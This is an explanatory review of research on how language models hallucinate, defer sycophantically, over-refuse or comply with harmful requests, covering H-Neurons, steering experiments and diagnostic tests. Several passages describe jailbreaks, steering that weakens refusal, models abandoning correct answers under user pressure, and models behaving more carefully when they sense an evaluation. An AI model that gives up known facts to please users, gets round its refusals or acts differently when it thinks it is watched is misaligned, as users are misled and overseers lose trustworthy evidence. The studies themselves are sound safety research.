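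Human reviewers compared the two versions on requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. This is stronger evidence than the graders' scores, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and so were not applying the rules used in training.

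GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points for dual-use requests and 10 points for malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other respects, so comparing the two versions of the smaller model shows the effect of the new training more clearly.

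Later tests suggest models still produce safe completions in only a minority of the cases designed to call for them. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which combines images with text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of any model family, averaging only 7.9%. The best single model, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9% but was also the least consistent when the inputs changed slightly. These low rates could mean that training on text requests carries over poorly to images.

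Models have returned to refusing outright in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of dual-use prompts about biological research and gave partial answers to 6.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and gave partial answers to 21.3%. All three versions of Claude Opus tested refused every prompt. Developers may have decided that even partial answers in biology are too risky, and safeguards outside the model may account for some of the refusals, so these figures do not show that safe-completion training failed.

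A fair evaluation has to check whether a model adjusts its help to the purpose of a request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) does this by giving models harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of roughly the same task. Graders also have to agree on which answers are safe, and they disagree most about partial answers. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline responses. The disagreements centred on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Safe-completion training encourages many such answers, and its reward depends on a grader's judgment of them.

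## Whether one disposition to comply lies behind several errors

Training a model on helpful answers can weaken its refusals, and in long conversations models give up both correct answers and refusals. One explanation is that a single tendency to go along with the user produces several of these errors. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *H-Neurons*, based on the activity of individual neurons. They call it *over-compliance*, a disposition to satisfy a request even when doing so means saying something false or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents a botanist's birthday and a model that explains how to build a weapon have the same fault, because each gives the user what they asked for.

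The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is false.
2. Amplifying those neurons generally makes the model more likely to accept false premises, misleading passages, unfounded objections and harmful requests.
3. The same neurons already predict false answers in the base model, and post-training changes them little.
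4. Therefore a general disposition to comply, formed in pretraining, underlies all these errors.

There is good evidence that a few neurons can predict false answers to factual questions, but much weaker evidence that those neurons carry a disposition to comply.

### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without ever saying "I don't know". This removed questions on which the outcome depended on chance.

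GPT-4o then marked the words that carried each answer, such as a name or a date, and the researchers measured how much each neuron contributed at those words. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so they defined

contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖,

where h_j is the neuron's output, h is the whole layer's output, and the bars denote length.

Next, they trained a probe to distinguish the answer words in false answers from the answer words in true answers and the filler words in both. The training loss penalized the size of the probe's weights in a way that drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the "H-Neurons" (H for hallucination). Depending on the model, they made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

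On new trivia questions, the probe correctly classified 70–84% of answers as true or false, compared with 56–68% for a probe that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, it was right 87–97% of the time in four of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it was right only 43.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. The random-neuron probe reached 80.9% on these questions in Mistral-7B, so this test may be easy for some models for reasons that have little to do with H-Neurons.

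This procedure does not compare complying with declining, because the model answered the question in both groups, whether its answer was true or false. The selected neurons might respond to a weak memory or to uncertainty rather than to compliance. The claim about compliance therefore depends on what happens when researchers change the neurons' activity.

### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of every H-Neuron by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model ran. Setting α to 0 silences the neurons, and setting it to 3 triples their activity. The researchers measured the effect on four kinds of compliance:

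- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- following a passage that contradicts the facts, such as a false account of Marie Curie
- abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- answering one of 390 harmful questions, each combined with a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get past a model's refusals.

All four kinds of compliance generally increased with α. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0, which silences the neurons, to 3, which triples their activity, adds about nine points of compliance in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

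Compliance did not always rise steadily with α. On false premises and harmful questions, some models complied less at intermediate values. As α rose, Gemma-3-4B gave in to the user's objection more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's activity outside its normal range.

Silencing the neurons reduced compliance and amplifying them raised it. General damage to the model doesn't easily explain this overall pattern, because damage would more likely have similar effects in both cases. The researchers also chose the size of the neuron set partly so that silencing it would preserve the model's performance on trivia. But they report comparing H-Neurons with random neurons only for detection, not for scaling, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to H-Neurons.

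It is also somewhat unclear what the tests measure. A user who supplies a passage often wants an answer based on it. The benchmark marks such an answer as correct, but Gao and colleagues count it as over-compliance. The test in which the user objects uses ordinary factual questions, including trivia, but it measures how often the model abandons a correct answer, not how often its first answer is false. The scaling results therefore don't show that H-Neurons cause a model to invent a birthday.

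The neurons might instead signal uncertainty. A model that treats its own knowledge as unreliable might reasonably accept a user's premise, rely on a passage over its memory, or back down when a user objects. Over-compliance better explains why a model would answer harmful questions, since it is less clear how uncertainty would lead to that.

### What the base models show

Gao and colleagues investigated when the neurons acquired their role by applying the probes, without retraining them, to the base version of each model. The probes still predicted false answers much better than chance, with scores above 86% for the Mistral models on trivia. They also measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's weights. On a scale where 1 means the least changed neuron and 0.5 is average, the H-Neurons in Mistral-Small averaged about 0.97. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above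 0.58, so those H-Neurons may have been only slightly more stable than a typical neuron.

This is good evidence that pretraining creates a signal that distinguishes false answers from true ones. It fits the statistical argument, cited by Gao and colleagues, that base models must guess at some facts. But the researchers did not scale the neurons in base models, so they have not shown that the neurons affect compliance before post-training. The signal's link to compliance could form later, because post-training can attach new behaviour to an existing signal, as it apparently did when it connected unfamiliar names to abstention in Gemma 2.

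### Whether the neurons carry a general signal

A general disposition should be detectable whatever the subject of a question. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate probes on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code, then tested each probe on all six subjects. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on their own subjects and 0.563 on the others, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

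The gap appeared in all five models. Transfer between law and science was better than average, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions, but some pairs fell well below chance. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually ranked the right answers as more suspect than the wrong ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature, but several of their tasks hardly involve hallucination. In the finance task, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code task it decides whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label in either task is an error but not an invented fact. The probes may also have learned which label the model gave. If most errors are "yes" in one task and "no" in another, a probe trained on the first can score below chance on the second even if the errors don't have opposing mechanisms.

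Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found better transfer when all the questions were factual. They tested Gemma 3 4B on general trivia, biomedical questions and questions people had typed into a search engine. Probes trained on one set and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.87. The signal therefore seems to carry over between kinds of factual question but not to every kind of mistake, which makes it narrower than a disposition that affects all requests.

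The same study casts doubt on whether so few neurons are involved. When two neurons rise and fall together, either can supply the same information, so the penalty used to find H-Neurons tends to keep one and drop the other, and slightly different data may reverse the choice. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron the probe had left out. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons. The "under 0.1%" figure is therefore the share of neurons a probe needs, and many more may carry the signal.

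### Whether the neurons cause false answers

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled H-Neurons in three models and measured ordinary errors, which Gao and colleagues' four tests did not measure. Silencing the neurons changed the rate of wrong answers in their own subject by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons indicate errors but have too little influence to cause them. Because other neurons carry similar information, they may perform the same function when a few are silenced.

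Cavus and colleagues found a small effect. Silencing nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, only about one point less of a drop. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

If H-Neurons made the model guess, silencing them should have produced fewer false answers and perhaps more abstentions. The scoring counted abstentions as wrong answers, so it can't show whether this happened. Accuracy may have dropped because the model declined to answer some questions it would otherwise have got right, or because silencing the neurons harmed its general ability. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability and acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation.

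### When steering towards truth weakens refusal

If one disposition to comply causes both hallucination and harmful answers, an intervention that reduces hallucination should make a model refuse more harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Llama-3-8B.

To look for a direction associated with hallucination, they first trained a small addition to the model's weights that could change activity along only one direction. The training data paired questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with wrong answers. Positive steering along this direction should make false answers more common, and negative steering should make them rarer. The table shows the results. Its harmful requests come from two test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

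| Steering strength | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, StrongReject | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 (no steering) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −1 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −4 | 68.7% | 61.3% | 23.0% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

The trade-off is large only under strong steering. At a strength of −2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and harmful answers on AdvBench by 1.4 points. At −5, accuracy rose by 11.7 points and harmful answers by 74 points.

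Strong steering may simply have damaged the model. Some of the harmful replies that Mahmoud and colleagues print begin with malformed phrases such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", which suggests that the steering disrupted the start of the reply, where a refusal would normally appear. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) report that steering a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, strongly against hallucination reduced its coherence score to 40%, although they used a different direction.

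But a badly damaged model would probably not have become more accurate on TruthfulQA, and the text after the malformed openings is fluent. The steering may therefore have damaged refusal more than the model's ability to answer. Measuring coherence and general ability at each steering strength would help settle this.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same trade-off with two published methods for making models more truthful, so it isn't specific to their direction. Their count of harmful answers may be too high, though. In one example they list as a successful attack, the request was for help starting a fire that spreads quickly, and the model answered with a guide to lighting a campfire safely. In another, about malicious software, the answer mostly restates the request as a list of tasks.

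### What "more truthful" means

A model can become more truthful by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining when it would have been wrong. These have opposite implications for over-compliance, because only abstaining makes the model less willing to answer. Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as giving correct answers without holding back harmless information. By this definition, a model that declines less often can count as more truthful.

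The paper's main example is a question about race and crime. The original model refuses to answer, while the "truthful" version gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up. The paper presents this as a more truthful answer, but it looks more like a hallucination by a model that has stopped refusing.

If steering mainly made Llama 3 more willing to answer, it could have raised both its accuracy and its rate of harmful answers. The result would then be consistent with a general disposition to comply, and would show only that the direction was misnamed. To test this, the researchers would need to count correct answers, false answers and abstentions on TruthfulQA separately at each steering strength, because accuracy can rise whether correct answers replace false ones or abstentions.

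### Shared attention heads and separate features

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by an overlap between the parts of the model that produce hallucinations and refusals. They disabled one attention head at a time and calculated

influence = (drop in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (drop in log-probability of the right answer).

A positive value means the head normally favours the wrong answer. The same method identified heads that favour refusing harmful requests over answering them. The two groups overlapped, and steering towards truthfulness weakened both. Disabling the 20 heads with the greatest overlap made the model answer many more harmful requests.

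The test compared this model with the intact one, not with a model that had 20 other heads disabled, so general damage could explain part of the effect. The overlap also doesn't fit a single disposition to comply, because such a disposition should favour false answers and work against refusal, whereas these heads favour both.

One head can carry several kinds of information, so Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for separate features within the shared heads. They selected features linked to refusal but not to hallucination and protected them during further fine-tuning. If g is the change that fine-tuning would normally make, they used

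g⊥ = g − Πg,

where Πg is the part of g that lies in the space of the refusal features. This lets the model learn from the new data while leaving those features mostly alone.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 on common-sense questions in the usual way raised the share of AdvBench requests it answered from 0.8% to 2.9%. With the protection, the share was 0.6%. The difference was larger when a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers: the model answered 55.2% of AdvBench requests without protection and 4.0% with it. Protecting random features instead left the rate at 40.0%, so the choice of features mattered. In the version trained on harmless data, accuracy on one form of TruthfulQA also rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5%. Training can evidently affect hallucination and refusal separately, even where they share attention heads.

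### Training that joins or separates the errors

Tang and colleagues provide evidence from training experiments that hallucination and harmful compliance are connected. They fine-tuned three models on examples of either sycophancy or hallucination, then tested them on harmful requests from HarmBench. In some versions of the experiment, they also added a hallucination direction to the model's activations during training and removed it afterwards. If the added direction already produces the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it.

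| Model | Harmful requests answered after sycophancy training | After hallucination training | After hallucination training with the added direction | Hallucination score after training with the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Training on hallucinations led to far more harmful answers than training on sycophancy did. If one disposition produced all three errors, the two kinds of training should have had more similar effects. But the datasets may differ in other ways, and the study reports only one run for each condition.

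The added direction reduced harmful answers much more than hallucination. It therefore affects refusal as well as the trait it is meant to control, and hallucination and refusal do not rise and fall together. On another set of unsafe requests, the steered Qwen models still complied about 25–43% of the time. Opposing hallucination strengthened refusal here but weakened it in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. One study intervened during training and the other while the model ran, which may explain the difference.

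*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that models trained to comply with harmful requests also invented facts about things that don't exist. Further training reduced the inventions but left the harmful compliance largely unchanged.

Interventions on sycophancy can affect refusal even if no single disposition lies behind both. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering models towards sycophancy generally made them answer harmful requests more often, which is what we would expect if both came from a disposition to comply. But steering towards some traits with no obvious connection to compliance also changed how often models refused. In five of the six models, the angle between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction best predicted the effect.

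If a steering direction has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction, a push of 10 units along it removes 2 units of activity in the refusal direction, whatever trait the steering was meant to control. When Li and colleagues removed this overlap from the steering directions, steering affected refusal less. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) likewise found that a steering direction's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect. An accidental overlap between directions could therefore explain some results that look like evidence of a common cause.

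### Different patterns for different failures

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the errors across a whole model instead of starting with a few neurons. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Gemma 2 2B, then grouped those that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels", by analogy with brain maps. They described each parcel's apparent function and compared its activity in normal and faulty responses.

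Hallucination alone had at least two patterns. When the model gave false answers on TruthfulQA, the parcels for recalling facts were active, but those for checking claims were less active than in true answers. The model seems to have retrieved a familiar association without checking it. In false answers to direct factual questions, the parcels involved in retrieval were poorly coordinated. Better checking might help with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but it would not supply a fact that the model had failed to retrieve.

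When the model failed to refuse a harmful request, parcels associated with moral and legal judgment were less active than in successful refusals, and parcels for planning and giving instructions were more active. Sun and colleagues put sycophancy and failed refusal in the same broad class because both mainly involved parcels that control the response. They class hallucination separately, as a failure in how the model selects and combines information. The map is therefore consistent with a connection between sycophancy and harmful compliance, although the two errors show different patterns of activity.

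These comparisons use a different dataset for each error, so some of the differences may come from the questions. A trivia question and a request for malware would activate different parcels even if one disposition governed both answers. Interventions are better evidence that the parcels affect the errors. Adjusting those linked to failed refusal raised the model's refusal rate on AdvBench from 38.3% to 98.6%, and adjusting those linked to hallucination improved factual accuracy. Researchers could test for a common cause by applying the refusal adjustment to factual questions and the hallucination adjustment to harmful requests.

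Two other studies suggest partial connections. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that suppressing refusal tended to make models more sycophantic, while successfully reducing hallucination generally had few side effects. This supports Sun and colleagues' grouping, although Tang and colleagues found a stronger connection between hallucination and harmful compliance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that agreeing with a user's false claim and lying involve many of the same attention heads in 12 open models. The models represented agreement on matters of opinion separately, which adds to the evidence that there are separable kinds of sycophancy. A mechanism shared by agreement and lying need not extend to hallucinations such as an invented birthday, since the model has no true date to conceal.

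### What over-compliance predicts about over-refusal

Over-refusal is the hardest of the four errors to explain by a disposition to comply, because it is a failure to comply. If the disposition is general, weakening it should make a model refuse more requests, both harmless and harmful. Among otherwise similar models, those more disposed to comply should hallucinate more and over-refuse less.

A simple model shows why the disposition can't explain both refusal errors by itself. Suppose an assistant answers whenever its willingness to comply, c, exceeds the danger it perceives, d. It perceives more danger in a programmer's question about killing a process (d = 0.6) than in a well-disguised request for spyware (d = 0.4). At c = 0.5, the assistant refuses the programmer and helps with the spyware. Raising c to 0.7 makes it answer both requests, and lowering c to 0.3 makes it refuse both. No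 value of c makes it answer the programmer and refuse the spyware request, so it has to judge danger better to get both right.

Refusal triggers fit this distinction because they can make a model refuse a harmless request however willing it is to comply in general. A disposition to comply could still affect the balance between the two errors. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering models to answer more harmless requests that look harmful mostly preserved their refusals of plainly harmful ones, but made the models easier to jailbreak. This would be expected if the steering made the models more willing to comply in general, with the most effect on requests that disguised their danger.

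None of the three H-Neuron studies measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Gao and colleagues' four benchmarks all measure whether the model complies when it shouldn't, so a model that refused everything would do well on the test with harmful requests. They acknowledge that turning the neurons up or down is not enough to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

The missing experiment would take fairly few resources. Researchers could repeat the scaling from 0 to 3 on ordinary requests and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with random neurons from the same layers as a control. If silencing H-Neurons made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, this would support a general disposition to comply. If it reduced compliance only with harmful requests, the neurons' effect would be more selective, and "over-compliance" would describe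 it better than "compliance". If random neurons had the same effect, the scaling results would provide little evidence about H-Neurons in particular.

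## How to tell which mechanism produced an error

Suppose a user writes, "I think this medicine is safe with alcohol. Is that right?" The leaflet warns against drinking, but the model replies, "Yes, that's fine." The reply is false and agrees with a mistaken user, so it counts as both hallucination and sycophancy. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may have learned nothing, or something false, about this medicine. It may have had no settled answer and guessed. It may have learned the warning but deferred to the user. Or it may have only slightly favoured "safe" but left out its uncertainty.

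Several of these explanations can be true at once. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. The model's *lead* is ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the probability of its own answer and p₂ is the probability of the answer the user suggests. The *push* is how much the claim reduces the lead. The model adopts the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

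Suppose that, without the user's opinion, the model gives the correct answer, "unsafe", a probability of 73% and "safe" 27%. "Unsafe" then leads by 1.0 in log-odds. If the user's opinion shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward "safe", the lead becomes −0.5 and the probability of "safe" rises to 62%. If the model had started at 98% for "unsafe", the lead would have been 3.9, and the same opinion would have left "unsafe" at about 92%. The error in the first case therefore has two causes, since either firmer knowledge or less deference would have prevented it.

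### Removing and reversing the opinion

The simplest test is to leave out the user's opinion and ask "Is this medicine safe with alcohol?" in a new conversation. The original and neutral wordings each need perhaps 20 runs, because a single pair of replies can differ by chance. If the model nearly always gives the warning when asked neutrally, it had the fact available and something in the user's original wording changed its answer. If it still says "safe", the error doesn't depend on the user's opinion, although the model may also tend to defer to users.

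Deleting the opinion also deletes the words "safe with alcohol", which can affect the answer on their own. To control for this on multiple-choice questions, Yao and colleagues used a sentence that names an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"). This sentence had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest claim they tried, in which the user insists on the answer. The medicine test therefore needs a version that says only, "One possible answer is that it's safe."

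Next, the tester reverses the opinion to "I think this medicine is dangerous with alcohol." The table shows how to interpret the main patterns.

| No opinion | User says "safe" | User says "dangerous" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous | Knows the warning but defers |
| Varies | Safe | Dangerous | Has no settled answer and follows the user |
| Safe | Safe | Dangerous | Holds a false answer loosely and defers |
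| Safe | Safe | Safe | Gives a false answer whatever the user thinks |

A model with no settled answer may reasonably treat the user's claim as evidence, so following the user is not always a fault. Changing the speaker helps to test whether the model is doing this. If it is, a pharmacist's opinion should move it more than that of a friend who is usually wrong. The base models in Yao and colleagues' study already distinguished between speakers this way. A stranger described as nearly always wrong moved them about as much as a bare mention, while a professor moved them by about one unit of log-odds more.

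The tester should also keep the user's opinion in its original place in the conversation. The post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they had got right when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came after the model had answered.

### Sampling the answer many times

If the model guessed, repeated runs should give different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, turned this idea into a widely used measure. Their method generates ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Don't drink with it" and "Avoid alcohol while taking it" count as one. The *semantic entropy* is then

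−Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten warnings give an entropy of 0, and five warnings with five assurances give 0.69.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. Entropy computed from the exact wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. But grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method indicated uncertainty even though the answers agreed.

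A more serious limit is that the method misses errors a model makes consistently. If all ten sampled answers say the medicine is safe, the entropy is zero whether or not they are right. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the work, and described confident, systematic failures as the most dangerous kind. For the same reason, the tester should leave the user's opinion out of the prompt when sampling. If that opinion is false, a model that always defers to it will give the same false answer every time, and the entropy will again be zero.

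Later work mostly reduced the computation the measure requires. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity in a single run, though *SEReDeEP* (2025) estimates that this loses about 10% of precision. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. Neither method helps detect errors that the model makes consistently. *PARALLAX* (2026) also reports that detectors needing extra runs of the model did little better than chance on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents.

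### Errors made despite knowledge

A model that says "safe" every time may still have the warning stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the passage up to just before the fact, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four separate questions. Two of these were reversed, such as "Which band first played at this club?" instead of "Where did this band first play?"

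By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as stored and four to count as known. But with reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, which would be hard to explain if the facts were missing.

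For the medicine, the tester could supply the leaflet up to the section on alcohol and let the model continue. A warning would suggest that the model has learned the fact. But many leaflets warn against alcohol, so the model might just be reproducing a common pattern. To check, the tester should repeat the test with a medicine whose leaflet has no such warning.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also make a model misstate a fact it normally gets right. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) asked three open models each trivia question six times, and counted a question as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was. It then changed the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal all six times, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Adding another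 instruction to be factual corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions but only 1–3% on unknown ones. Some of this difference comes from how the questions were selected, because a question that a model gets right six times and then wrong after one change to the prompt is one it will often get right again after another.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with milder changes, which caused errors on 3–14% of known questions. They then steered the models' activity towards the pattern found in correct answers, which corrected 13–21% of the errors on known trivia questions and 5–7% on unknown ones. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the difference supports the distinction because steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. A measure of uncertainty would miss the 9–43% of errors on known questions that the models made with high certainty.

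The model may also have learned each relevant fact but fail to combine them. For example, it may have learned that the tablets contain a certain drug and that this drug is dangerous with alcohol, yet still call the tablets safe. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) created 2,925 questions of this type for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. They also asked about the deciding facts separately.

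Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist on 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly. This share ranged from 36% to 80% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. A high share means that teaching the model more facts would prevent few of its errors, not that the model is unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share but made only 92 errors in total. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations made no errors.

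Semantic entropy hardly detected these mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.518 on questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew both facts. A method that compared the answer with both profiles reached 0.926. Likewise, checking the medicine's leaflet is a better way to find the error than measuring the model's uncertainty, though the leaflet won't show what caused the error.

### Permitting "I don't know" and asking for confidence

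The tester can now add, "If you don't know, say so." If the model abstains, it was probably guessing before. If it still says "safe", it may hold a false belief, or its habit of answering may be too strong for the instruction to overcome. The tester should also add the sentence to some questions that the model answers correctly. If it abstains on those too, the instruction has made it cautious in general, and its abstention on the medicine question is little evidence that it was guessing.

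Telling a model that it may refuse can also help test whether an error came from deference. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain why one drug was safer than another when both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt said they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When the prompt also told them to recall what they knew about the drugs, each refused 47 and gave the right reason.

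These models had the knowledge, so missing facts can't explain why they complied. Chen and colleagues tested the permission and the reminder separately and together, so they could tell the two effects apart. With both additions, the number of times Llama 3 8B refused outright without giving the correct explanation rose from 1 to 33. The model may just have become readier to refuse, but a tester who counted refusals without checking the reasons would conclude that it had learned to use its knowledge.

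The tester can check whether the wording was at fault by asking for a confidence rating in a new conversation, presenting "It's safe" as somebody else's answer because models tend to overrate their own. If six runs in ten produce the answer "safe", all worded as flatly as "Yes, that's fine", and the model rates that answer at 55%, the wording hid the model's uncertainty. A rating of 95% would be harder to interpret, because stated confidence often reflects whether the model is going to answer more than whether the answer is right.

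Token probabilities are not a neutral check on that rating, because post-training can inflate the model's preference for its top answer. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the top answer's typical lead over the second-best by two to twenty, while accuracy on most of their question sets changed by only a few percentage points. A large lead in a finished assistant may therefore come from post-training, and a tester who treats it as a sign of knowledge will overlook guesses.

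### Reading internal activity

A probe might show whether the model registered that the user was wrong, but what the probe detects depends on its training examples. If every sycophantic example agrees with the user and every honest one disagrees, the probe can succeed by detecting agreement instead of sycophancy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against this by including examples of honest agreement, in which a professor states a true belief and the model confirms it. These make up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples.

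Even so, overall accuracy could be misleading. If half the examples were sycophantic, a probe that detected only agreement would classify all of those correctly and 71% of the others, for an accuracy of about 86%. Accuracy on honest agreement alone is the useful measure, because such a probe would score zero on it.

Probes for false statements have a similar weakness. Cheang and colleagues found that these probes mostly detect whether a model is recalling something, so a probe could classify a strong but false association between the medicine and "safe" as knowledge. Three detectors based on internal activity reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.66 on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists.

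A probe shows only correlation, even when its inputs are carefully chosen. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as causal detection. Chen, Fan and colleagues calculate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature directly raises the score of a wrong token over the right one, keep the top 100 of 131,072 features, and train a probe on them. The calculation gives good reason to suspect those features, but only an intervention could show that they cause the error.

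### Diagnosing a wrongful refusal

Suppose the user instead asks, "How do I kill the craving for a drink while I'm on this medicine?" and the model refuses. The tester should first rule out causes other than learned refusal. If the model answers once the leaflet is added to the conversation, it probably declined because it lacked the knowledge. If it answers once the tester removes the system prompt or the company's surrounding software, the cause may lie outside the weights.

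The next step is to remove harmless cues one at a time while keeping the meaning. For example, "kill the craving" becomes "stop the craving", then "this medicine" becomes "this treatment". A neutral edit of the same size, such as changing "How do I" to "How can I", shows how much the refusal varies with any rewording. Xue and colleagues' graded paraphrases apply the same idea to whole details of a request.

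Removing one word at a time can fail to identify the cause when several words each add to the refusal. Suppose the model refuses when a request's danger score exceeds 0.5, and "kill", "drink" and "medicine" each add 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Removing any one word leaves 0.6, so the model still refuses, and the tester may wrongly conclude that none of the words matters. Removing the words in pairs, or adding them one at a time to a request the model answers, would reveal their combined effect. A probe of the model's activations at the end of the request could then help to show whether the model represented the request as harmful or refused for some other reason.

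All these tests send a model many similar prompts, which may resemble an evaluation more than an ordinary conversation. If the model responds more carefully because of this resemblance, the error may disappear for a reason unrelated to the edit. The tester should therefore rerun the original wording alongside each new version. If the original no longer produces the error either, the edit did not remove it.

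### Finding the stage of training

Researchers with access to a model's *checkpoints*, the versions saved during training, can repeat the tests at each stage. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models and concluded that sycophancy includes two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims placed before the question. Giving up an answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" mostly appeared during post-training. The three base models they could test for this rarely did it, except on some low-confidence answers, and every post-trained version did it more than its base model.

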